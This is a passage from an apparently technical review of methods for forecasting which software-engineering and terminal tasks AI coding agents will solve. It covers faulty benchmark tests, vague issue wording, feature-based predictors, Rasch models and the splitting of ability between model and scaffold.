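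OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set contains more short tasks, but success also rose among tasks with the same estimated time, so the discarded tasks were harder for agents than their estimated times implied.

The time estimates also predict which of the 500 tasks agents solve. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed three tools that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 49% to 53% of the benchmark. The best tool, OpenHands, solved 44% of the tasks that developers expected to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and its total implies that it solved about 73% of the 196 tasks rated under 15 minutes. No tool solved more than 20% of the 45 tasks expected to take over an hour. Predicting OpenHands's results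 from the time bracket alone would give an AUC of about 0.68, compared with 0.58 for predicting the average 2025 run on GAIA from that benchmark's levels.

The clarity ratings are much less useful on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI removed every task with a poor clarity rating. The research group Epoch AI points out that this makes the issues clearer than the ones engineers usually face. To measure the effect of clarity, researchers have to use the discarded tasks or make clear issues vague. Using developers as raters is also expensive, and Ge and colleagues have a language model rate tasks from the same benchmark instead.

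### Faults that the screening missed

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, at about 80%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they found. The faults made success extremely difficult or impossible in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

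| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | The original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

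All 82 tasks had passed the earlier screening by three developers. They make up 16% of the benchmark, which may contain more faulty tasks because the audit left out those that o3 solved consistently. Krsteski and Meyer look for such faults among tasks that turn out much harder than forecast.

A faulty task can also be easy for a model that has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A forecast for such a task would have to account for the model's training data.

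To prevent these problems, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) gave agents a list of requirements and an interface specification along with each issue. Yet OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. The Decoder describes one example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

Some faults in SWE-bench Pro make a task easier, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. The best agent passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If 30% of those tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Labeling a task only as "broken" is therefore a poor way to predict failure.

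### Missing facts, several readings and a single accepted answer

Researchers use "ambiguity" for several problems that affect agents differently. One is a missing fact, such as the error message a user saw when a program crashed. The agent may be able to recover the message by running the program, or the user may be able to supply it.

An issue can also have several acceptable readings. In one SWE-bench task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they have missed something. A developer could make the argument work, remove it, or keep it and warn users that it does nothing. If the tests accepted any sensible response, this uncertainty would hardly reduce an agent's chance of success.

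The actual test accepts only a deprecation warning with an exact wording, which the project's developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see. A better programmer would be no more likely to guess the wording, and asking the user wouldn't help, because the user didn't know it when reporting the problem.

A program can find some of these cases before any rollout. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares the reference solution with the new tests and lists every new name that one of them defines and the other uses. For a task in the Ansible project, the list includes the function `get_best_parsable_locale`, which the tests import, so an agent that wrote the same function under another name would fail. In a sample of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose solutions introduce new names, 66 had at least one such name. The method doesn't check whether the issue already states the name, so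 some of the 66 tasks may be fair.

Adding the listed names to the agent's instructions removes this guesswork. With the names, their locations and how to call them, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the 131 tasks. Longer lists, with up to 17 names per task instead of about one, raised this only to between 92 and 95. A detailed request may also be easy because it contains part of the answer. For example, a full hint for the Ansible function is 13 times as long and includes the command to run, the preferred settings and the error to raise.

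### Making clear issues vague

To isolate the effect of clarity, researchers can remove information from an issue and leave the code, the tests and the necessary fix unchanged.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarise all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the details needed to solve them. Agents worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full issue. Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to working from the summary alone. The table shows how close each model came to its success rate with the full issue.

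| Model | Success after asking, as a share of success with the full issue |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% |

The comparison is imperfect because agents with the full issue also received the developers' discussion of it, and the simulated user could name the files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it got those file names and 38% of the others.

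Agents rarely asked questions unless they were encouraged to. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave each model either the full issue or the summary, and checked whether it asked questions only when it had the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved correctly 89% of the time with strong encouragement and 74% with neutral instructions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it scored 50% under every instruction. The effect of a vague request therefore depends on the model, its instructions, and whether anyone is available to answer.

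The summaries removed most of the detail at once. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed particular kinds of information instead. They first read developers' comments on 112 issues with an underspecification rating of 2 or 3, and sorted the missing information into six categories:

- details of the error
- the expected behaviour
- guidance on how to implement the fix
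- external references, such as documentation
- steps to reproduce the problem
- software versions and settings

GPT-5 then rewrote clear issues to leave out one to three of these categories. On 700 rewritten issues, an agent using the open model Seed OSS 36B succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% on the originals. The log-odds of success fell from −0.25 to −1.17, as if each task had become about 0.9 units harder.

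Error details were the most strongly associated with success, followed by implementation guidance, though the confidence intervals for the categories overlap, so this order is uncertain. An error message often includes the name of the file where the program failed, which narrows the search. Implementation guidance is also partly a hint about the solution, so removing it can make a task harder even if the request remains clear.

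Asking good questions recovered most of the loss. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the questions, and the agent solved 36.8% of the vague issues with them. It solved the same share with GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 per issue, compared with 3.0 for the smaller model.

### The CoderForge study

Deleting text shows that information matters, but not how much of the ordinary variation in difficulty comes from unclear writing. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) looks for the sources of this variation in CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of about 258,000 attempts at 51,000 tasks. All the attempts used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, with a limit of 100 steps.

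The analysis covered 45,769 of the tasks, which came from 1,553 repositories and averaged 4.8 attempts each. The agent solved 49.8% of them on every attempt, 17.7% on some attempts, and 32.5% on none.

A program recorded 54 features of each task without using a language model to judge them. Thirteen describe the reference solution, such as how many files and separate blocks of code it changes. Fourteen describe the repository, such as its number of files and how deeply its folders are nested. The other 27 describe the wording of the request, including its length, pronouns and chains of conjunctions.

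Al-Haque and Johnson trained predictors on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The main target was whether the agent would solve a task at least once. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, did best, with an AUC of 0.863. Logistic regression, which like the linear logistic test model uses a weighted sum of the features, reached 0.750. The table gives XGBoost's results with different groups of features. Its last column gives results for a harder target, the share of attempts that succeeded.

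| Features | Number | AUC | Variance in success rate explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 13 | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Wording of the request | 27 | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Reference solution and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| Repository and wording | 41 | 0.839 | 36.1% |
| All | 54 | 0.863 | 40.6% |

Al-Haque and Johnson ranked individual features by their SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The three strongest were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate edits, and the average distance between edits in a file. Together these made up 29% of the total contribution. The number of top-level folders in the repository ranked fourth. Higher values of all four raised the predicted chance of failure.

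The features also interact. A task from the Nikola project had the lowest forecast, a 1.3% chance of success, although its fix was only moderately large. One of the main reasons was the repository's wide top level. At the other extreme, a Pygments task that needed a fix in two places had a forecast of 99.7%, and the agent solved it.

The predictor explains 41% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. Most of the remainder must come from stable differences between tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest that some of it is luck, but with five attempts at every task, mixed results on 17.7% of tasks would contribute at most about 5% of the variance.

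### Familiar repositories and grammatical ambiguity

Much of the repository features' success may come from how Al-Haque and Johnson split the data. They randomly assigned individual tasks to training and testing, and each repository supplied about 29 tasks on average, so most test tasks came from repositories that were also in the training data. Tasks from one repository have nearly the same file count, folder depth and size, and these numbers can identify the repository almost as well as its name. The predictor could therefore learn that the agent usually fails in a particular repository without learning anything about the effect of size.

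School grade played a similar role in the forecasts for reading questions. A test that withheld whole repositories would separate the two explanations. Until someone runs one, the AUC of 0.839 applies to new tasks in projects already in the predictor's training data, and it may be much lower for other projects.

The weak result for wording need not conflict with the experiments in which vague issues cut success by almost half, because the wording features measure grammar, such as how many nouns a pronoun could refer to. A grammatically simple request can still omit the error message, and a reader can usually tell what a pronoun means from context. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that their features don't separate harmless ambiguity from the kind that leads to a different change in the code. Their result is evidence against predicting difficulty from grammar, but it doesn't show how well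 missing information would predict it.

They did find that wording mattered more for tasks of middling difficulty. A wording feature was among the five that contributed most to the forecast for 70.3% of tasks with forecasts near the average, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. This is partly due to how they chose the groups. A forecast stays near the average when the features of the fix and the repository have little effect or cancel out, so even a small effect of wording can rank highly.

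Length is an unreliable sign of clarity too. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that agents did best on issues of up to 150 tokens. Success fell as issues approached 500 tokens and rose again beyond that, a pattern that a single weight for length would not capture. The rise is probably because the longest issues contain error logs and code examples.

### Small fixes that no agent found

The three tools that Liu, Liu and colleagues compared also did worse on SWE-bench Verified tasks with scattered fixes. They solved 55% to 58% of tasks whose reference solution changes one file, and 11% to 25% of those where it changes several. But the reference solution is only one possible fix. Agentless, one of the three tools, solved 13 of the tasks whose reference solution changes several files, and it changed only one file in 12 of them.

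Some tasks with tiny fixes are very hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 19 agents on the 500 tasks in *Beyond Resolution Rates* and found 55 tasks that no agent solved. Twelve of the 55 need a change of at most ten lines in a single file. Developers had expected four of these to take less than 15 minutes and the other eight less than an hour, so a forecaster relying on fix size or time estimates would not have expected them to be so hard.

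Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 unsolved tasks with 25 that needed equally small fixes and that every agent solved. Of 90 features, five differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce, but the three clearest differences are probably real. All three concern the tests. On average, a fix had to make 2.4 failing tests pass in the unsolved tasks, compared with 1.2 in the solved ones. Three of the unsolved tasks had only one such test, so the number of tests is an imperfect warning.

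The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but usually changed the wrong part of the program. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution each time a user saves and reloads it on certain screens. The reference solution uses three lines to restore the original value during saving. The agent instead edited four files to stop the display code from doubling the value.

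Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the agents' changes with the reference solutions and attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about how the parts of a program fit together. A valid fix that the tests unfairly rejected would also look like a mistake in this comparison, and OpenAI's audit shows that unfair tests are common among the tasks agents fail.

On 416 of the 500 tasks, at least one agent succeeded and at least one failed. Agents with the same language model but different scaffolds had the same result on 71% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents with the same scaffold but different models had the same result on 47% to 88% of tasks. Some of this agreement is expected, since two agents that each solve 78% of tasks would agree on about two-thirds of them by chance. Still, the weights from CoderForge would probably work better for Qwen3-Coder in another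 scaffold than for a different model.

### Which features need the reference solution

The strongest features in the CoderForge study come from the reference solution. The table lists what a forecaster needs in order to record each kind of feature.

| Feature | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|
| Size and layout of the repository | The code |
| Length and grammar of the request | The issue |
| Missing information | The issue and a person or model to judge it |
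| Number of tests that must start passing | The hidden tests |
| Lines deleted, number of edits and their spread | The reference solution |
| New names shared by the solution and the tests | The reference solution and the hidden tests |

A company with a new bug usually has the code and the issue but no reference solution. In the CoderForge study, features of the code and issue gave an AUC of 0.839, slightly below the 0.863 with the reference solution included. The company might get similar accuracy if it had already run the same agent on many other bugs in the same repository. For a repository with no record of the agent's earlier results, the wording of the issue adds little, and nobody has measured how much the size of the repository would help.

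## Predicting coding agents' success from a task's files

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge and colleagues use a task's description, repository, hidden tests and reference solution to predict which coding agents will solve it. They want benchmark designers to be able to adjust the difficulty of draft tasks without paying to run agents on them. Designers have the hidden tests and reference solution, which a company with a new bug lacks.

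### What coding agents cost to run

Running an agent once on SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to Shi and colleagues. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images, cost more than $1,000 for two of the three models they list and over $2,200 for the most expensive. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. Developers pay again for every version of an agent they test. At $400 a pass, rerunning the 134 agents whose SWE-bench Verified results Ge and colleagues use would cost over $50,000.

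Published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one 50-task run from its token counts and got $41.76, but the leaderboard listed $489.29. The figures differ because the two calculations treat cached prompts differently. An agent sends the model the whole history of the attempt at every step, and providers charge less for text they have just processed, so ignoring this discount can greatly overstate the cost. The paper also found that running only medium-difficulty tasks can make the full benchmark look cheaper than it is, probably because agents take more steps on hard tasks.

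In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) put the cost of all runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks at more than $47,000. They estimate that running only 14 tasks per benchmark, for $8,144, would rank the models with a reliability of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

### Four benchmarks

Ge and colleagues took agents' results from public leaderboards for four benchmarks.

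| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolves a reported issue in a Python project | 500 | 134 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolves harder issues in a wider range of projects | 730 | 14 |
| GSO | Speeds up a program to at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version | 102 | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Does a job by typing commands, such as counting the tokens in part of a dataset | 89 | 112 |

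Agents attempt each Terminal-Bench task several times, and Ge and colleagues count the task as solved if at least half of the attempts succeed. They fit the Rasch model to these results and then train a second model to predict the fitted difficulties from the tasks' files.

### An embedding and fifteen ratings

To get an embedding, Ge and colleagues give an openly available language model the task's description and reference solution. The prompt ends by asking how difficult the task is for a coding agent, from 0 to 1. The embedding is the list of numbers inside the model at the last token of the prompt, not the model's answer. It should reflect difficulty as well as topic because the question comes at the end of the prompt. Prompts longer than 8,192 tokens lose their beginning, so a task with a very long solution can lose its description.

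They also use 15 judge ratings, which language models give on written scales like those of Zhou and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 gives 12 of them after reading the description, the tests and the reference solution. GPT-5.4 gives the other three after exploring the repository, with instructions to run 8 to 15 commands and not to solve the task. The table describes six of the scales.

| Rating | Lowest score | Highest score |
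|---|---|---|
| Hint at the solution (0 to 3) | The description gives no hint | It gives the exact solution or detailed steps |
| Specialised knowledge (1 to 5) | Basic Python is enough | The fix needs obscure interfaces or protocols |
| Description of the error (1 to 5) | Vague symptoms | An exact error message or a precise account of the failure |
| Debugging (1 to 5) | The cause is obvious | Finding the cause takes a deep investigation |
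| Complexity of the solution (1 to 5) | A one-line change | A change to the program's architecture, or subtle edge cases |
| Concentration of the fix (1 to 5) | Changes across many modules | A change within one function |

The other nine cover the reasoning required, how unusual the task is, how hard a solution is to check, how much of the code matters, whether the bug is a common type, the risk of side effects, how well the tests cover edge cases, the size of the codebase, and the complexity of its programming languages.

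### Ridge regression

Like the linear logistic test model, the predictor adds up weighted features. Ordinary regression would choose the weights that minimize squared error on the training tasks. But an embedding has thousands of numbers and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so those weights could fit the training difficulties exactly and still predict the difficulty of new tasks badly.

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights w and the constant c that minimise

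Σ_i (b_i − c − w_1 x_i1 − … − w_p x_ip)² + λ (w_1² + … + w_p²)

Here b_i is the fitted difficulty of task i, x_ij is the value of its feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every forecast moves towards the average difficulty.

When the model has only one feature, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty multiplies the ordinary weight by n / (n + λ), where n is the number of training tasks. With 400 tasks and a λ of 100, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40.

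The penalty also spreads weight over features that carry the same information. If two ratings are nearly identical, a weight of 0.6 on one of them adds 0.36λ to the total, while 0.3 on each adds only 0.18λ and gives almost the same forecasts. This makes the forecasts more stable, but it also makes a single rating's weight a poor measure of how much the property it rates matters.

Ge and colleagues choose λ by testing different values within the training tasks. When they combine the embedding with the ratings, each gets its own λ, because a penalty strong enough for the embedding's thousands of numbers could suppress 15 useful ratings. They also tried estimating the weights directly from the agents' successes and failures, as the linear logistic test model does. This worked about as well on three of the benchmarks and slightly worse on GSO.

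### One task worked through

Suppose a calendar program exports some events on the wrong day. The bug report lists the affected events but includes no error message. The fix changes one function that converts time zones. The ratings and weights in the table are invented, and the task's other nine ratings are assumed to be average.

| Rating | This task | Average task | Weight per point | Effect on difficulty |
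|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint at the solution | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Specialised knowledge | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Description of the error | 3 | 4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Debugging | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Complexity of the solution | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Concentration of the fix | 5 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The effects add up to 0.7. On a scale that Ge and colleagues fitted to all four benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified has an average difficulty of −0.87, so the task's predicted difficulty is −0.87 + 0.7 = −0.17. Claude Opus 4.5 in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold has an ability of 2.14. Its log-odds of success are its ability minus the task's difficulty, 2.14 − (−0.17) = 2.31, which is a 91% chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same scaffold has an ability of −2.12 and a 12% chance.

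### Forecasts for held-out tasks

Ge and colleagues divided each benchmark into five groups and tested the predictor on held-out tasks. The table gives the AUC. The baseline predicts the agent's average success rate for every task, so it can't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. The last two columns come from Rasch models that use agents' actual results on the tasks.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Embedding | Ratings | Both | Rasch model, result withheld | Rasch model, all results (upper bound) |
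|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The features clearly improve the forecasts on all four benchmarks, but combining the embedding with the ratings is only slightly better than using the better of the two alone. Ge and colleagues compare their forecasts with the upper bound, but the column before it is a fairer target, because there the Rasch model is fitted to most agents' results on a task but not to the result being predicted.

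With many agents, a Rasch model predicts withheld results almost as well as the results used to fit it. AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of results from a Stanford group, reports a separate Rasch fit to the same 134 agents, with an AUC of 0.946 on the results used for fitting and 0.941 on a withheld fifth. On GSO, which has only 15 agents, the fairer target is 0.81. Features taken from the files therefore predict GSO results almost as well as the results of about a dozen other agents on each task do. That comparison may overstate the features' accuracy, because the combined predictor beat the GSO baseline by an average of 0.07 over 20 random divisions of the tasks, compared with 0.09 in the table.

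The features close slightly more than half of the gap between the baseline and the fairer target on SWE-bench Verified, and about 40% of it on Terminal-Bench. The embedding and the ratings both miss something that makes those tasks hard or easy for many agents at once.

Splitting tasks at random also puts tasks from the same project in both the training and test sets, as in the CoderForge study. SWE-bench Verified has about 42 tasks per project, and *SWE-Bench Pro* has about 66, with 731 public tasks from 11 repositories. An embedding can easily reflect which project a task comes from, so the AUCs for these two benchmarks apply to new tasks from projects that are also in the training set.

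### What the tests and the reference solution add

Ge and colleagues repeated the ratings as they gave the judge more files, starting with the description and adding the repository, the tests and finally the reference solution. At each stage they kept the 15 ratings with the largest weights, so that an improvement could not come from using more ratings.

| Files available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
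|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| + repository | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| + tests | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| + reference solution | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The tests help most on SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that some of its hidden tests require behaviour the issue never mentions, as OpenAI's audits found. On GSO, almost all the gain comes from the reference solution. A GSO task names a function and supplies a script that times it, but these give little idea of how to make it faster. The solution shows whether the speed-up takes a few lines of Python or a rewrite of the underlying Rust code.

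The second row is the relevant one for a company with a new bug. Without the tests or the solution, the AUC is 0.05 lower on SWE-bench Verified and 0.07 lower on GSO, and it hardly changes on the other two benchmarks.

For the main forecasts, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the reference solution before giving any of its 12 scores, so the solution can influence nearly all of them. The debugging scale, for example, measures how hard it would be to find the cause given the bug report, but a judge that has seen a two-line fix may find the cause obvious. A company without a reference solution therefore can't reproduce the other scores just by leaving out the one that describes the solution.

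### Splitting ability into model and scaffold

A forecast also needs the agent's ability. Ge and colleagues replace the single ability in the Rasch model with the sum of one for the language model and one for the scaffold:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_model + θ_scaffold − b

This lets them put several benchmarks on one scale. Different leaderboards rarely test the same combination of model and scaffold, so if each combination had its own ability, little would connect the difficulties on one benchmark with those on another. Individual models and scaffolds appear on several leaderboards much more often, so estimating their abilities separately links the benchmarks.

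In the fit to all four benchmarks, the average difficulty is −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO. Model values range from −5.01 for GPT-3.5 to 3.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scaffold values from −2.95 to 1.45. The ability of 2.14 in the worked example is the sum of 2.61 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.46 for mini-SWE-agent, with a small discrepancy from rounding. The scaffold values are much less certain, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once in the data. Such a scaffold tends to get a high value if it appears with a strong model.

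To test the split, Ge and colleagues withheld agents whose model and scaffold both appeared in the training data, but never together. The AUC for these new pairings was 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench, close to the upper bounds of 0.95 and 0.93. Predicting from each task's solve rate alone gave 0.85 and 0.84. These figures are higher than those for held-out tasks because other agents had already attempted every task, so the tasks' difficulties were known.

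Ge and colleagues also tried four other ways of combining the two abilities, including taking the larger or the smaller of them, but the sum predicted withheld results best. They then estimated models' abilities from only the Terminal-Bench runs that used one scaffold, Terminus 2, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with the model abilities from the split. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the average model had been tested in only three scaffolds, including Terminus 2. SWE-bench Pro and GSO can't be used to test the split, because each uses the same scaffold for every model.

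Adding a model's ability to a scaffold's ability assumes that a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success by the same amount for every model and every task. Hardy and colleagues found large departures from this assumption. They measured how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, where 1 means identically. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on a benchmark of web tasks (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. They also estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves even if the total number stays the same.

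*Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, running Qwen3.5 on 7,102 shared tasks. The tasks' solve rates under the two scaffolds had a rank correlation of 0.67. If changing the scaffold shifted every task's difficulty by the same amount, the tasks would rank the same under both, apart from luck. Luck probably explains some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, but not necessarily all of it. SWE-agent solved 47% of the tasks and OpenHands 33%. The order is reversed in the split by Ge and colleagues, with OpenHands at 0.55 and SWE-agent at −0.71. The versions and tasks differ, but one would expect such a reversal if a scaffold suits some models better than others. Ge and colleagues warn that model and scaffold abilities may stop being independent as companies train models together with their own scaffolds.

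### Placing a wholly new model

The split can't forecast the success of a model or scaffold that appears in none of the results, because it estimates ability only from those results. Truong and colleagues tried predicting a model's ability from the amount of computation used to train it, but many companies don't publish that figure.

The remedy is to run the new model on a few tasks, chosen one at a time as in an adaptive test. Ge and colleagues simulated this on SWE-bench Pro, using difficulties predicted from the other three benchmarks. Each time, they picked the task on which the agent's estimated chance of success was closest to 50%. With fewer than 30 tasks, this method measured agents' abilities more reliably than choosing tasks at random.

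If the task difficulties were known exactly, an ability estimate based on 30 runs, each with a 50% chance of success, would have a standard error of 0.37. An error of that size would move a 50% forecast to 41% or 59%. The uncertainty is larger when the difficulties are predicted.

### Forecasts for held-out benchmarks

In the hardest test, Ge and colleagues trained the predictor on three benchmarks and forecast results on the fourth. They held out only SWE-bench Pro and GSO, because the other two have many models and scaffolds that appear nowhere else. The baseline was the model's average success rate on the training benchmarks.

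| Held-out benchmark | Baseline | Embedding | Ratings | Both | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| GSO | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The ratings did best on both, and adding the embedding made the forecasts worse. Zhou and colleagues found the same advantage for ratings on unfamiliar question benchmarks, where the links between wording and difficulty probably did not hold.

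The ratings beat the baseline by 0.125 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.105 on GSO. These gains are larger than those on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, even though this test is harder, probably because of a flaw in the baseline. A model tested only on SWE-bench Verified has a higher average success rate than an equally good model tested on harder benchmarks, so the baseline ranks models badly. The split corrects for this, so some of the improvement must come from better estimates of ability, not from the ratings. Giving every task the same difficulty and keeping the split abilities would show how much the ratings add.

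GSO has only 102 tasks, so the 95% interval for its gain runs from 0.04 to 0.17. Because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, these scores don't show whether the predictor got the overall difficulty of a new benchmark right.

### Choices made on the same benchmarks

Ge and colleagues collected 28 ratings and picked by hand the 15 that worked well on all four benchmarks. To limit overfitting, they made this selection on a different random split of the tasks from the one used for the final results. But the tasks were the same, so the selection could still favour ratings that happened to fit them. Because they used all four benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and GSO also influenced the selection before serving as held-out benchmarks. The embedding model was the best of 17 on SWE-bench Verified, where the AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.82.

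The choice of judge affects the combined predictor's AUC more on GSO than on the other benchmarks, where it varied by at most 0.02. On GSO, the AUC was 0.80 when Claude Opus 4.6 provided 12 of the ratings, 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.70 with GPT-5.4, which is slightly below the baseline. Ge and colleagues chose Opus after seeing these results, so its GSO score may be partly luck.

Al-Haque and Johnson object that ratings from a language model are hard to reproduce, whereas a program that counts edited lines gives the same result every time. They suggest using such counts as inputs to a predictor like this one. Their results also raise a doubt about weighted sums. In the CoderForge data, ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum, explained 17% of the variance in success rates. Decision trees explained 41%, although part of that advantage may have come from differences between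 repositories that the trees picked up.

On Terminal-Bench, the judge also saw the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard for each task. Ge and colleagues kept the label because a designer usually has a rough idea of a task's difficulty. That is reasonable if a designer is using the method, but the result is a poor guide to what a judge can infer from the files alone. The embedding's prompt doesn't include the label, and the embedding still beat the baseline by 0.04. The ratings did better by another 0.03, which could come from the label.

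### Whether changing a feature changes the difficulty

A designer revising a draft task needs to know how a change would affect its difficulty, but the predictor's weights reflect correlations across different tasks. In the worked example, if the designer adds the exact solution to the bug report, the hint rating rises from 0 to 3. The predicted difficulty then falls by 0.9, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's predicted chance of success rises from 12% to 26%. An agent given the exact solution should do much better than that. People may write more hints for bugs that are hard to explain, which would make hints look less helpful than they are.

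Developers may write more thorough tests for complicated bugs. If so, adding edge cases to the tests for a simple bug would raise its predicted difficulty without making the repair much harder. Alternatively, thorough tests may themselves make tasks harder by catching incomplete fixes. Ge and colleagues think this is more likely, but acknowledge that their experiments can't show which explanation is right. They propose building versions of a task that differ in only one respect, as Embretson did with matrix puzzles.

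### Testing on later models

A designer wants to know how hard a task will be for models that don't exist yet. The tests by Ge and colleagues mix older and newer models, so when they forecast a recent model's result on a withheld task, that model's results on other tasks have already helped set the weights. A stricter test would fix the ratings and weights using only models released before a certain date, then estimate each later model's ability from a few runs and forecast its results.

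Such a test would show whether the weights still hold for newer models. Specialised knowledge, for example, may stop being an obstacle for them, as carrying a digit did for older pupils in Luxembourg. Newer models are also more likely to have seen the solutions to public tasks.

New tasks would reduce this contamination. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems that people wrote for the benchmark rather than taking them from solved issues. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. DeepSWE runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, whose ability has already been estimated, so a forecaster would only have to estimate the abilities of the new models. But its solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro, so many of its tasks might get the top score for complexity. The score would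 then not separate hard tasks from very hard ones.

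## Predicting difficulty across seventeen agent benchmarks

The four benchmarks that Ge and colleagues studied all involve code or a command line. Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict difficulty for a wider range of work, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Their agents repair software, navigate live websites, solve cybersecurity challenges, train machine-learning models and do office jobs that need several tools. The 497 agents combine 216 language models with 90 scaffolds, and the average success rate is 54%.

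Many of the tasks are not really agentic. Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level exam questions), MathArena (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and BFCL Live (single function calls) mostly need only one reply. The forecasting study used an early version of a collection of results, and *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the full collection. In the full collection, these four benchmarks account for 56% of the tasks across the 17 benchmarks. The share in the study may differ, because Krsteski and Meyer kept only 5,230 of an initial 7,266 tasks.

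### How AUC rewards a forecast that can't tell tasks apart

Krsteski and Meyer fit a Rasch model to all the results and then try to predict the fitted difficulties. Before doing so, they show that AUC is a poor measure of how good such predictions are.

Suppose an agent of ability θ₁ succeeded on a task with predicted difficulty d₁, and an agent of ability θ₂ failed on a task with predicted difficulty d₂. The forecasts put this pair in the right order if

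θ₁ − d₁ > θ₂ − d₂

which is the same as

θ₁ − θ₂ > d₁ − d₂

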